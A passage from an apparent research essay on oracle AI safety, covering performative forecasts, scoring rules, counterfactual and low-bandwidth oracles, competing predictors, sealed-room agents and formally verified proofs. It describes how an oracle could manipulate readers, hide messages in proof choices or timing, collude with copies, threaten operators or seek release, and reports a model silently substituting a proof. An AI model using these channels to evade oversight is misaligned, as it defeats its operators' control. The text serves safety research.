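The errors can be fairly large. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and a randomly generated $f$, the best report under the quadratic score was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it brought about, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. These are toy cases, so they are little evidence of how much influence a real oracle would have.

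The results also depend on what the designers can observe. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation. But in a model that includes audits, he constructed a simple class of rules that does deter it.

### Which training methods reward steering

All this assumes that the oracle takes its own influence into account when it maximises its score. Whether training would produce such an oracle depends on the method.

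Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an oracle whose forecast is adjusted, once the outcome is known, towards one that would have scored better. The adjustment is calculated with the outcome treated as fixed, so the oracle isn't rewarded for having caused it. Under suitable conditions, this training leads to self-consistent forecasts.

A simpler version replaces each forecast with the true probability that the last one produced. In the restaurant example, a forecast that starts at 50% moves to 60%, then 62%, then 62.4%, and approaches 62.5%. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 70% goes to 40%, and one that starts at 70% or above goes to 95%. The starting point is an arbitrary way to decide whether a bank suffers a run, but at least this method doesn't select the run because it is easy to predict.

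Other common methods do reward steering. Policy gradients, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, reinforce forecasts according to their total score, including any part that comes from changing the outcome. A search over training settings also rewards steering if it keeps the setting with the best total score.

Avoiding these methods may not be enough. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model might learn to search through its possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. If it learned this from historical data, where its forecasts could not affect anything, the search would do no harm until people started acting on its answers.

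### Oracles that ignore their own influence

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any connection between its choice of forecast and the world it is forecasting. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as constant, so it sees only one best forecast and no value in using its forecast to steer events.

One way to get this is to have the oracle forecast what would happen if people read a simple stand-in forecast instead of its own. If the stand-in for the restaurant is 50%, the oracle answers 60%. But once the newspaper prints 60%, the true chance is 62%. Ignoring its own influence therefore makes the oracle somewhat less accurate, and the error can be much larger when people respond strongly to the forecast.

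The harder problem is training such an oracle. Its forecasts cannot affect the outcomes in historical data, so a consequence-blind oracle and one that would use its forecasts to influence outcomes if it could may get identical scores throughout training. Hudson and Treutlein say that consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and that they know of no way to make it more likely. Armstrong and O'Rorke's proposal to grade only unread answers is a partial attempt to produce consequence-blindness, and Bengio and colleagues pursue a similar property by never selecting a model for the effects of its predictions.

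Self-consistent forecasts can also return when there are several oracles. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices, and each oracle predicts as though nobody will read its own answer. Each must still account for the other's answer, which people will read. If one oracle's forecast isn't self-consistent, the other will adjust to it, so the two can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. Which one they settle on could again be arbitrary.

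### A separate forecast for each decision

Another remedy is to ask what will happen under each decision that people might make in response. The Covid oracle had no correct answer to whether there would be a large outbreak. With separate forecasts, it can correctly answer that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several air pollution scenarios.

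Boeken and colleagues show that the correct answer no longer depends on the forecast if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome. The decisions therefore have to be described in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what he would order. A pessimistic forecast might lead him to order something cheap, which he then doesn't enjoy.

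Conditional forecasts give an oracle a new way to manipulate people, because people test only the forecast for the decision they make. Suppose city engineers can repair a water main by method A, which works half the time, or method B, which works a quarter of the time. They will use whichever method the oracle rates higher. If it reports honestly, they choose A and its expected quadratic score is $-0.25$. If it rates A at 20% and B at 25%, they choose B and its expected score rises to about $-0.19$. The forecast for B is accurate, and the engineers don't find out that the forecast for A was false because they never try A.

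The example follows one by Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution for a single predictor if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. There are ways round it if one of these conditions is dropped:

- The engineers could sometimes choose at random, and give more weight to the score when they happen to choose an unlikely method. But they would need to give every option some chance, including any that would be disastrous.
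- They could reward the oracle for good results. This again means specifying what they want. Boeken and colleagues show that a small added reward for accuracy would then make the forecast for the chosen option honest too, provided there is a known minimum gap between the expected results of any two options.

Boeken and colleagues also propose a way to stop rewarding predictability. They estimate the term $f(p)(1-f(p))$ from repeated outcomes and cancel it, so the oracle loses points only for the error $(p-f(p))^2$. With this correction, the best report for the restaurant would be the honest 62.5%. In the bank example, 40% and 95% would both earn a perfect expected score, so the oracle would be neither rewarded nor penalized for announcing the run. The method also needs at least two outcomes for each decision that follows the forecast, so it can't grade a forecast of a one-off event.

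### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to make predictors compete. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Two or more predictors each give a forecast for every option.
2. For each option, the decision-maker keeps the most favourable forecast she has received. She then chooses the option that looks best.
3. Once she sees the outcome, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others.

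The predictors' scores always add up to zero, so if an option is equally easy for all of them to predict, none of them gains.

Suppose both predictors give the engineers the false 20% for method A. The engineers choose B, and each predictor has an expected score of zero. But either one could do better by reporting the true 50%. The engineers would follow the more favourable forecast and choose A, and the honest predictor would beat its rival by an expected 0.09.

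Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both predictors rate B at 60%, the engineers choose B. Either predictor could switch to the true 25% and win by about 0.12, because its rival's forecast would still lead the engineers to choose B.

Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker gets her preferred option and all the predictors report honestly on it. They also have no incentive to lie about the other options. Any rule that achieves this while treating outcomes alike must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to get this kind of honesty by accident.

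A large number of options need not be a serious obstacle. The decision-maker can split them into two groups, ask which group to keep, and repeat until one option remains. For 1,000 options, this takes about ten comparisons.

The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information to future work. It could matter a lot, because a predictor that knew more than its rival about method B might profit from steering the engineers towards B, where it would expect to win.

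The proof also assumes that predictors care only about their scores. If both give the same false forecast, neither scores worse than if both had been honest. The scheme relies on one of them departing from the shared forecast to score higher. Two copies of a model that had some other reason to prefer method B might both stick to the false forecast.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training signal included the effect of forecasts on decisions, so ordinary training rewarded manipulation. Models trained this way became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and her results kept improving.

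Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned to manipulate. The manipulation declined faster and further when two slightly different predictions from the same model competed than when Hudson only removed the reward for manipulating. The results are encouraging, but the simulated decision-maker followed a fixed formula, and the scheme has not yet been tested on real data, which is more complex.

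### Predicting a world that contains other AI systems

Even if one of these remedies works, and an oracle honestly predicts the world without trying to influence it, its answers could still be dangerous if other AI systems in that world do try to influence it.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider using a powerful predictor to produce plans or research. People might give it the opening of a future paper that solves an important problem and ask it to predict the rest. If the most likely author of such a paper is a malign superintelligence, an accurate prediction will be what that superintelligence would have written, including anything meant to manipulate its readers.

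The danger increases with how much people ask for. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 2% chance that a malign AI will be writing research papers by the date in question. If people ask for a modest advance that would appear in 60% of the futures with such an AI and 50% of the futures without one, the chance that the paper comes from a future with a malign AI is only about 2.4%. If they ask for a brilliant solution that would appear in 50% of the futures with such an AI but only 1% of the others, the chance is slightly over half.

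*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that asking a predictor for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. The approach is most promising if the predictor assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. If that probability is well below 50%, asking about a future that turned out well could work much better than simply hoping for one. Even then, careful questions protect only the people who ask them, and another team with a similar predictor might be careless.

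People could instead ask the oracle to predict a world in which nobody can build advanced AI. People in that world might still produce useful research on AI safety, as Hudson and Treutlein note, but they would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It is also unclear how to train an oracle to predict such a world, because there are no real outcomes from it to grade the forecasts against.

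## Can a system be rewarded only for answers that nobody reads?

An oracle that maximises reward gains from steering people only if its reward depends on what they do with its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's main design, the counterfactual oracle, removes this dependence by grading the oracle only when nobody sees its answer. Each question goes through five steps:

1. People ask about a quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next quarter, and name the source from which a program will later read its value.
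2. The oracle gives its answer, $o$.
3. A random process that the oracle can neither predict nor influence decides whether an erasure event, $E$, occurs. The probability is small, say 1%.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The program waits until $F$ is known and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule, $S(F,o)$.

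The reward is therefore $R = I_E \times S(F,o)$, where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise.

### Why manipulation earns nothing

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of an erasure. With the quadratic score, the expected reward for answering $o$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] \;=\; -\varepsilon\left(\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + (o-\mathbb{E}[F \mid E])^2\right).$$

The variance measures how unpredictable the outcome is. In the bank example, the equivalent term gave an ordinary oracle an incentive to announce a run. But here nobody reads the answer when $E$ occurs, so the answer cannot change $F$ and the variance is constant. Only the second term depends on the answer, and it is zero when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer.

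If the shakier bank's depositors would stay calm without a forecast, the oracle's best answer is the true 40%. A forecast of 95% could start a run only if people read it, and by then the oracle has already finished with a reward of zero. If nobody reads it, it scores worse than the true forecast because it is less accurate. Likewise, a message meant to talk the operators into releasing the oracle can work only if they read it, and then the oracle gets no reward for it.

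Everitt and colleagues draw a separate causal diagram for each case. When people read the answer, an arrow runs from the answer to the world, but no arrow runs into the reward because it is always zero. When the program grades the answer, the world affects the reward but the answer doesn't affect the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to change the world and a way to do so.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows both cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy but not in the other, and the reward depends only on the copy where they don't read it. In ordinary supervised learning, the system's answers also don't affect the correct answers it learns from. The counterfactual oracle keeps this property even for questions about events that a published answer could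 change.

### A forecast of 6 and a profit of 7.8

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If a forecast is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the company earns 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast.

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased answers. Its error fell to zero on those answers but not on published ones.

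Suppose a company would earn 6 without a forecast. The trained oracle predicts 6, and once people read this, the company earns $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. A published forecast $x$ would come true only if $x = 4.2 + 0.6x$, which gives $x = 10.5$. An investor who knew how the market reacts could work out the 7.8, but her forecast would be correct only if she kept it private, because publishing it would raise the profit to about 8.9.

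The experiment shows that a network can learn from erased answers alone. It provides little evidence about whether this method prevents manipulation, because a network that only learns one number per company could not have planned to manipulate anyone.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can still be useful, especially as a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that their own reactions will make false. If policymakers would do nothing without a forecast, a counterfactual version of the Covid oracle would predict that an outbreak is certain, and this warning would lead them to prevent the outbreak.

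The forecast becomes harder to interpret as people come to depend on the oracle. If traders use it every day, $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$ describes the market on a day when no forecast arrived, and traders may behave strangely then.

### Which questions can a program grade?

The oracle can answer only questions that people specify well enough for a program to grade. A doctor who asks whether a treatment will work learns something useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and the grader receives the result. The design therefore doesn't help with latent variables unless their true values are eventually observed.

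Within this limit, the questions can be fairly flexible. For example, people can ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. Suppose the oracle names an outcome, gives it probability $o$, and after an erasure earns $2o - o^2$ if the outcome happens and $-o^2$ if it doesn't. If the outcome's true probability is $p$, the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting $p$, which gives it $p^2$. This expected score is 0.36 for an outcome with a 60% chance and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome and reporting its probability honestly.

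Rare erasures also mean that the system rarely gets feedback. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 1,000 graded answers takes about 100,000 questions, and each grade on a one-year forecast arrives a year later. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but leave people with fewer answers to read. Asking many questions at once helps, because a single erasure then produces a grade for each of them.

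In Holtman's variant, the oracle learns a model of how the world responds to what appears on its screen, then plans in an altered version of the model where people always see a blank screen. In the real world, it displays the answer that would score best in that altered model, so no real answer is ever hidden.

The oracle has to predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having seen them face one. Actually erasing some answers would let it see these reactions. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would have told them as little about the present question as a blank screen.

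### Asking a second oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument breaks down if people who don't receive an answer put the same question to a second oracle, which is the obvious thing to do. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the erasures of the two oracles' answers. People want the first oracle to report $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1, E_2]$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads either answer. But its reward favours $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E_1]$, which includes the effect of the second oracle's answer.

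The company that would earn 6 earns 7.8 if people respond to an erasure by publishing a second oracle's forecast of 6, so 7.8 becomes the first oracle's best answer. If people would instead keep asking until a forecast was not erased, identical oracles could settle only on 10.5, the forecast that comes true when published, much like the two oracles that forecast semiconductor prices. Holtman notes that his variant has a similar problem if people who see a blank screen routinely consult another oracle.

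A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post where Armstrong presented the design, suggested making the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a very unlikely world full of frustrated users. With a 1% erasure probability, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million. He preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on asking again.

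### What would people ask it?

In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered a thousand dollars for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. In one of his own examples, a funder is choosing among a million AI safety projects. She commits that, if an erasure occurs, she will fund two random teams and compare their work after a year. She then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat its rival.

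As Armstrong reported in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai's winning suggestion was to ask for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, in some future period. If the oracle's answers were erased unread, researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would compare the oracle's predictions with the highest-rated ones. If the answers weren't erased, researchers could immediately read something close to their own future work.

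Comparing whole posts might take a machine-learning model, and Dai warned that the oracle could write text that attacks that model. A program that subtracts one number from another gives the oracle much less to attack. So as people ask for richer answers, they have to put more trust in a grader that a very capable system might fool.

Another entrant, cousin_it, suggested that users promise to write to their past selves if a week passes without an answer, making the message as useful as they can. They would then ask the oracle to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

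But cousin_it also won a prize for finding what Armstrong called the "bucket chain" flaw. The message might include another oracle's prediction of a later message, which might include a prediction of one later still. If a hostile AI took power in the world being predicted, it could write the message at the end of the chain to manipulate people today.

A partial remedy from the discussion is for users to stop consulting oracles for 30 days if a forecast covering the next 30 days is erased, which breaks the chain. Other people's oracles could still continue the chain, though, and the pause doesn't protect against a hostile AI that appears within those 30 days.

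The user evhub made a third proposal, in which the oracle predicts what a person would answer after asking the oracle simpler subquestions. The answers could then go beyond what the person could work out alone. Dai worried that the oracle might shape its answers to the subquestions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this shouldn't happen if the oracle optimizes only its score on the current question. evhub conceded that the proposal doesn't guarantee that training would produce such an oracle.

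### Does the system pursue the reward it was given?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument needs the same guarantee. A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with a manipulative message, giving up reward until somebody reads one and lets the oracle out. Armstrong answered that the reward covers only one episode, so later events don't matter to an oracle that maximises it. When the commenter objected that this just assumes the AI will behave well, Armstrong replied that designers choose the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time.

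That settles what the system should do if it pursues the reward, but not whether training produces a system that pursues it. Christiano made this distinction during the contest. He wanted arguments that training will find a model with the safe property, and was dissatisfied with arguments that a model trying to get a high reward would have it.

Erasing answers is also a poor way to catch a system with other aims. If 1% of answers are erased and the system gives only one manipulative answer, that answer has a 99% chance of being read.

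Even an oracle that does pursue its reward might not be safe if it reasons about copies of itself. Suppose it knows that similar oracles have answered questions before. If it sends a manipulative message, it may infer that the others probably did too, and that one of them may already have escaped and be about to release the rest. Sending the message doesn't cause this, but it leads the oracle to think its own release before shutdown is more likely. The causal diagrams can't show this incentive because they represent an agent that considers only what its decisions cause, an assumption Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

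Even a small incentive can matter. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, erasures occur 1% of the time and release would bring a reward of 1. An oracle that gives up an honest forecast loses at most 0.01 in expected reward. Sending the message therefore has the higher expected reward if the oracle estimates that it raises the chance of release by more than one percentage point. Making erasures rarer, as Armstrong preferred, lowers this threshold.

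### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent whose answers a person does read before rewarding it. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The agent maximises reward only within the current episode, and that reward is already fixed by the time its words can affect the outside world.

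This has two practical advantages over the counterfactual oracle. The operator can grade arguments or research proposals that no program could judge, and loses no answers. But like other systems rewarded for approval, the agent has an incentive to be convincing whether or not it is correct.

The agent considers many possible models of its environment and plans using the most probable one. A human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choices. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while needing the mentor less and less. The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers.

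The agent could still learn the wrong model of its reward. The reward might be the number the operator types or the number the computer has stored. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into arranging such tampering after he leaves.

To make such models less likely, the design penalises the memory that a model uses during an episode, but not between episodes. A model that may use $\ell$ memory cells starts with a probability proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If a model includes only the room's effect on the current reward, it doesn't have to simulate the outside world until the episode ends. A model where outside events also affect that reward has to simulate them during the episode. If this takes 20 extra cells and $\beta$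 is one-half, the second model starts out about a million times less probable. If both predict equally well, the data will never change that ratio.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. Their theorem, in words, is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode onward, the agent always uses a benign model}) = 1.$$

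Designers can therefore make this probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough $\beta$. But the theorem doesn't specify when that episode will come. Before then, there is only an informal argument that, long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards. A smaller $\beta$ also makes the true model less probable at the start, which weakens the paper's limit on how much help the agent will need from the mentor.

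The theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for preliminary evidence of this in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the above-median entries on a public leaderboard. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 400 and 1,600 for two walking tasks with 24 variables each. They claim only to show that the assumption is testable. The fourfold difference between the walking tasks suggests that a task's difficulty matters as well as its number of variables. The assumption must also cover models that correspond to nothing recognisable in the world, and it is less clear why those would need extra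 memory.

Even a perfectly unambitious agent might give convincing but wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the faults and try again, perhaps by asking the agent for the best argument against its last proposal. Their view seems reasonable for a mathematical proof, but less so for a drug or a pipe coating that people might use for years before finding the fault.

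They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves.

Nobody could run the algorithm as written, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. It avoids Christiano's objection because it maximises its episode's reward by definition, but the objection would apply to any neural network that developers trained to approximate it.

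## Does it help to allow only short answers or formal proofs?

A reward scheme offers little protection if training produces a system that pursues something other than the reward. Operators could instead restrict the system's answers, so that a system with bad aims has little means of pursuing them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, does this. The operators draw up a list $L$ of answers that could not lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one of them. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no.

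### A list of permitted answers

If the list of allowed answers is short, the operators can consider each one in turn. For example, engineers who ask which of 32 water mains to inspect first can think through what they would do for each main the oracle might name. This check doesn't become weaker as the system becomes more capable, because it already covers the worst answer available.

For more open questions, the operators could estimate the length $K$ of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter. The estimate has to allow for messages no human would think of, so it is largely a guess. Even twenty characters are enough for a web address or a chemical formula.

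The oracle earns its reward for one question at a time. Suppose $L$ is a list of companies and people want to know whose shares will do best next week. If the company that the oracle names comes $r$th out of $|L|$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{|L| - r}{|L| - 1},$$

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst.

People read every answer, unlike those that earn a counterfactual oracle its reward, so an answer can again affect its own accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". If $\emptyset$ stands for a blank answer, the condition is

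$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o') \mid o = \emptyset) \;=\; \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o')).$$

In words, the best answer must be the same whether or not the oracle gives one.

Suppose three shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle stayed silent. If naming a share attracts a few buyers and adds half a percentage point, the question meets the condition, since the 5% share does best whichever one the oracle names. The question fails if naming a share adds three points, because the oracle could name the 4% share, which would then rise by 7% and outperform the others, earning the oracle full marks.

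A question can also fail because acting on the answer makes it wrong, as with the Covid forecasts. If the oracle names the water main most likely to burst and the engineers immediately replace it, that main won't burst.

A person can grade an oracle that gives only short answers, which is an advantage over the counterfactual oracle. In Armstrong's contest example, the funder could fund both the project the oracle names and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better she thinks its project turned out. But this rewards the oracle for naming the project whose results will impress her most. That project may produce a lot of persuasive material, even though the oracle's answer is too short to contain much.

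### How short answers add up

Each yes-or-no answer supplies one bit of information, so twenty of them select among $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible messages, enough to spell any four-letter word. A thousand answers could spell about 200 letters. If the operators trust messages of up to 15 bits, they have no reason to trust the combined answers once they ask a sixteenth question, even though each answer was permitted.

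To use this, the oracle would have to give some answers for the sake of later ones. An oracle that pursues only its reward for the current question has no reason to do so. Resetting the oracle after each question, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) also lists as a control, would erase its memory of a plan. But a system with a longer-term aim might work out from the question how far the conversation had gone and what its earlier copies would have answered. Safety over a whole conversation therefore depends on what training has made the system pursue, and a list of permitted answers was supposed to make that matter less.

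Splitting one answer between two systems causes a similar problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any 5-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The operators ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

Suppose the engineers want a two-part pipe coating. One oracle chooses a resin from a list of 32, and the other chooses a hardener from a different list of 32. The engineers have checked that each of the 64 chemicals is safe to handle, but they have not checked the 1,024 possible pairs. The two oracles' choices might therefore combine to give off a poisonous gas.

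The two oracles don't need to communicate, because each can predict what the other will choose. Their incentive to cooperate depends on when they receive their rewards. If people can grade only the complete answer, both oracles gain when the combined message leads to their release. But if people can verify the first half, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second, so neither gains from the combined message.

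The best questions therefore break into parts that people can check one by one. A network of 1,024 pipe segments might have 32 districts with 32 segments in each. The engineers ask which district has the leak, confirm the answer with one measurement, and only then ask which segment. Without the system's answer, they could have needed 31 measurements to find the district if they can test only one place at a time.

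Checking also makes the number of possible messages matter much less. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million messages, but only one of them gets every answer right. If people can reject every wrong answer, the oracle can't exploit its choice of message.

### Answers that a program can check

Checking works best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The word "sorry" marks a gap in a proof, so a complete proof contains no "sorry", and it also adds no axioms of its own. Lean's kernel, which makes the final check, is small enough for experts to inspect.

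Requiring formal proofs meets the worst-case standard unusually well. A human evaluator might approve a wrong proof because it is convincing, but a proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so even a very capable system can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the kernel has a bug. Such a system might find a bug that people had missed, and Sarma and Hay warn that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in mathematical software to manipulate its users. Running several checkers written by separate teams would reduce this risk.

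A valid proof still proves only the formal statement, which may not mean what people wanted. Suppose engineers want to know that a reservoir will never run short. They write that supply minus demand is never below zero, and declare both quantities to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0. The statement is therefore true of every reservoir, even an empty one, so proving it doesn't show that theirs will meet demand.

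The formal proof may also differ from the written one that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem was that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised this expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but at $x = 0$ the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals $-1$. Without saying so, the model replaced the proof with a correct one, which Lean accepted.

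The paper found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a $1 million prize. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof. At one step, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Checking the Lean proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the written step is right.

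The theorem probably holds despite the mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But someone who learns the argument from the written paper is relying on a version that Lean hasn't checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. That rules out a perfect automatic translator. But a careful mathematician can still compare a formal statement with what she meant, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

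### Releasing only the verdict

Checking a proof also doesn't constrain which valid proof the system chooses. A theorem has endless valid proofs, which can differ in their names, examples and order of steps. If a proof has 100 places where two steps could come in either order, the system can hide a 100-bit message in it. A system could use this freedom to influence mathematicians while proving only true theorems.

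Operators can close this channel by combining both restrictions. People write the formal statement, and the system searches for a proof on an isolated computer. A small program then runs the checker, deletes the proof and prints either "proved" or "no proof found", so nobody reads anything the system wrote. The program should print its verdict at a fixed time, because otherwise the system could send information by varying how long it takes.

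A verdict of "proved" is more reliable than "no proof found." If the checker is sound, a statement marked "proved" is true whatever the system was trying to do. But "no proof found" might mean that the statement is false, that the proof was too hard, or that the system had a proof and withheld it. Suppose people submit twenty statements and the system can prove twelve. It can then select among $2^{12}$, or 4,096, patterns of verdicts by choosing which proofs to hand over. That is far fewer than the roughly one million patterns it could produce if it chose all twenty verdicts freely, and no pattern contains a false claim of proof. Rewarding the system for each proof gives it a reason not to withhold any, provided that it pursues the reward.

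Arbital's complaint about a system like this was that nobody could see how to use it to save the world. The verdict alone gives mathematicians none of the ideas in the proof, but it can be useful when people already have something they want to verify. Sarma and Hay note that people have mostly used theorem provers to verify critical software and computer hardware. Engineers who have written a program to control pumps might need only the word "proved" before they install it. If the AI also writes the program, the program is itself a long message from the AI, and its safety depends on whether the formal statement covers everything that matters.

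### How far checked answers now reach

Until recently, a design limited to formal proofs could have answered few important questions. Quartz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had published Astra's solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least ten years. All ten came with complete Lean proofs. According to Scientific American, experts then complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A proof checker can't detect this because it doesn't check credit or novelty.

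On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger set from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result had used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs.

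The release shows how much the Lean proofs matter. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the rest might be wrong. Within a day it had withdrawn three manuscripts, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one, and it had revised fourteen more. A proof checker catches sign errors, which human readers can miss.

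Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

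OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too. Without them, outsiders can't tell what the model is bad at, or notice if it fails strangely often on one kind of question.

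Some mathematicians suspect that the model also came up with some of the questions, and OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked. If a system that releases only verdicts chooses the statement as well as proving it, its answer can carry far more than one bit of information.

In late October OpenAI claimed another Millennium Prize result, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Other mathematicians can't check the proof until it is released.

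It seems that checked answers now extend well into research mathematics, but that people have both verified and understood far fewer results. Verification matters more than understanding for an oracle's safety. But most questions people would ask an oracle are about practical matters such as drugs, banks and water pipes, and their answers can't be formally proved.

### Proofs about the physical world

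In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof to such questions. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

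They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to supply this kind of guarantee before anyone treats their system as safe. They compare this requirement with the standards that already apply to critical infrastructure.

Suppose an AI controls the pressure in a water main that can withstand 10 bar. The world model states that pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second. A simple program measures the pressure every second and opens a relief valve if the reading is 9 bar or more, and the valve takes up to a second to work. Pressure could rise by 0.5 bar before the next reading and by another 0.5 bar while the valve opens, so it never exceeds

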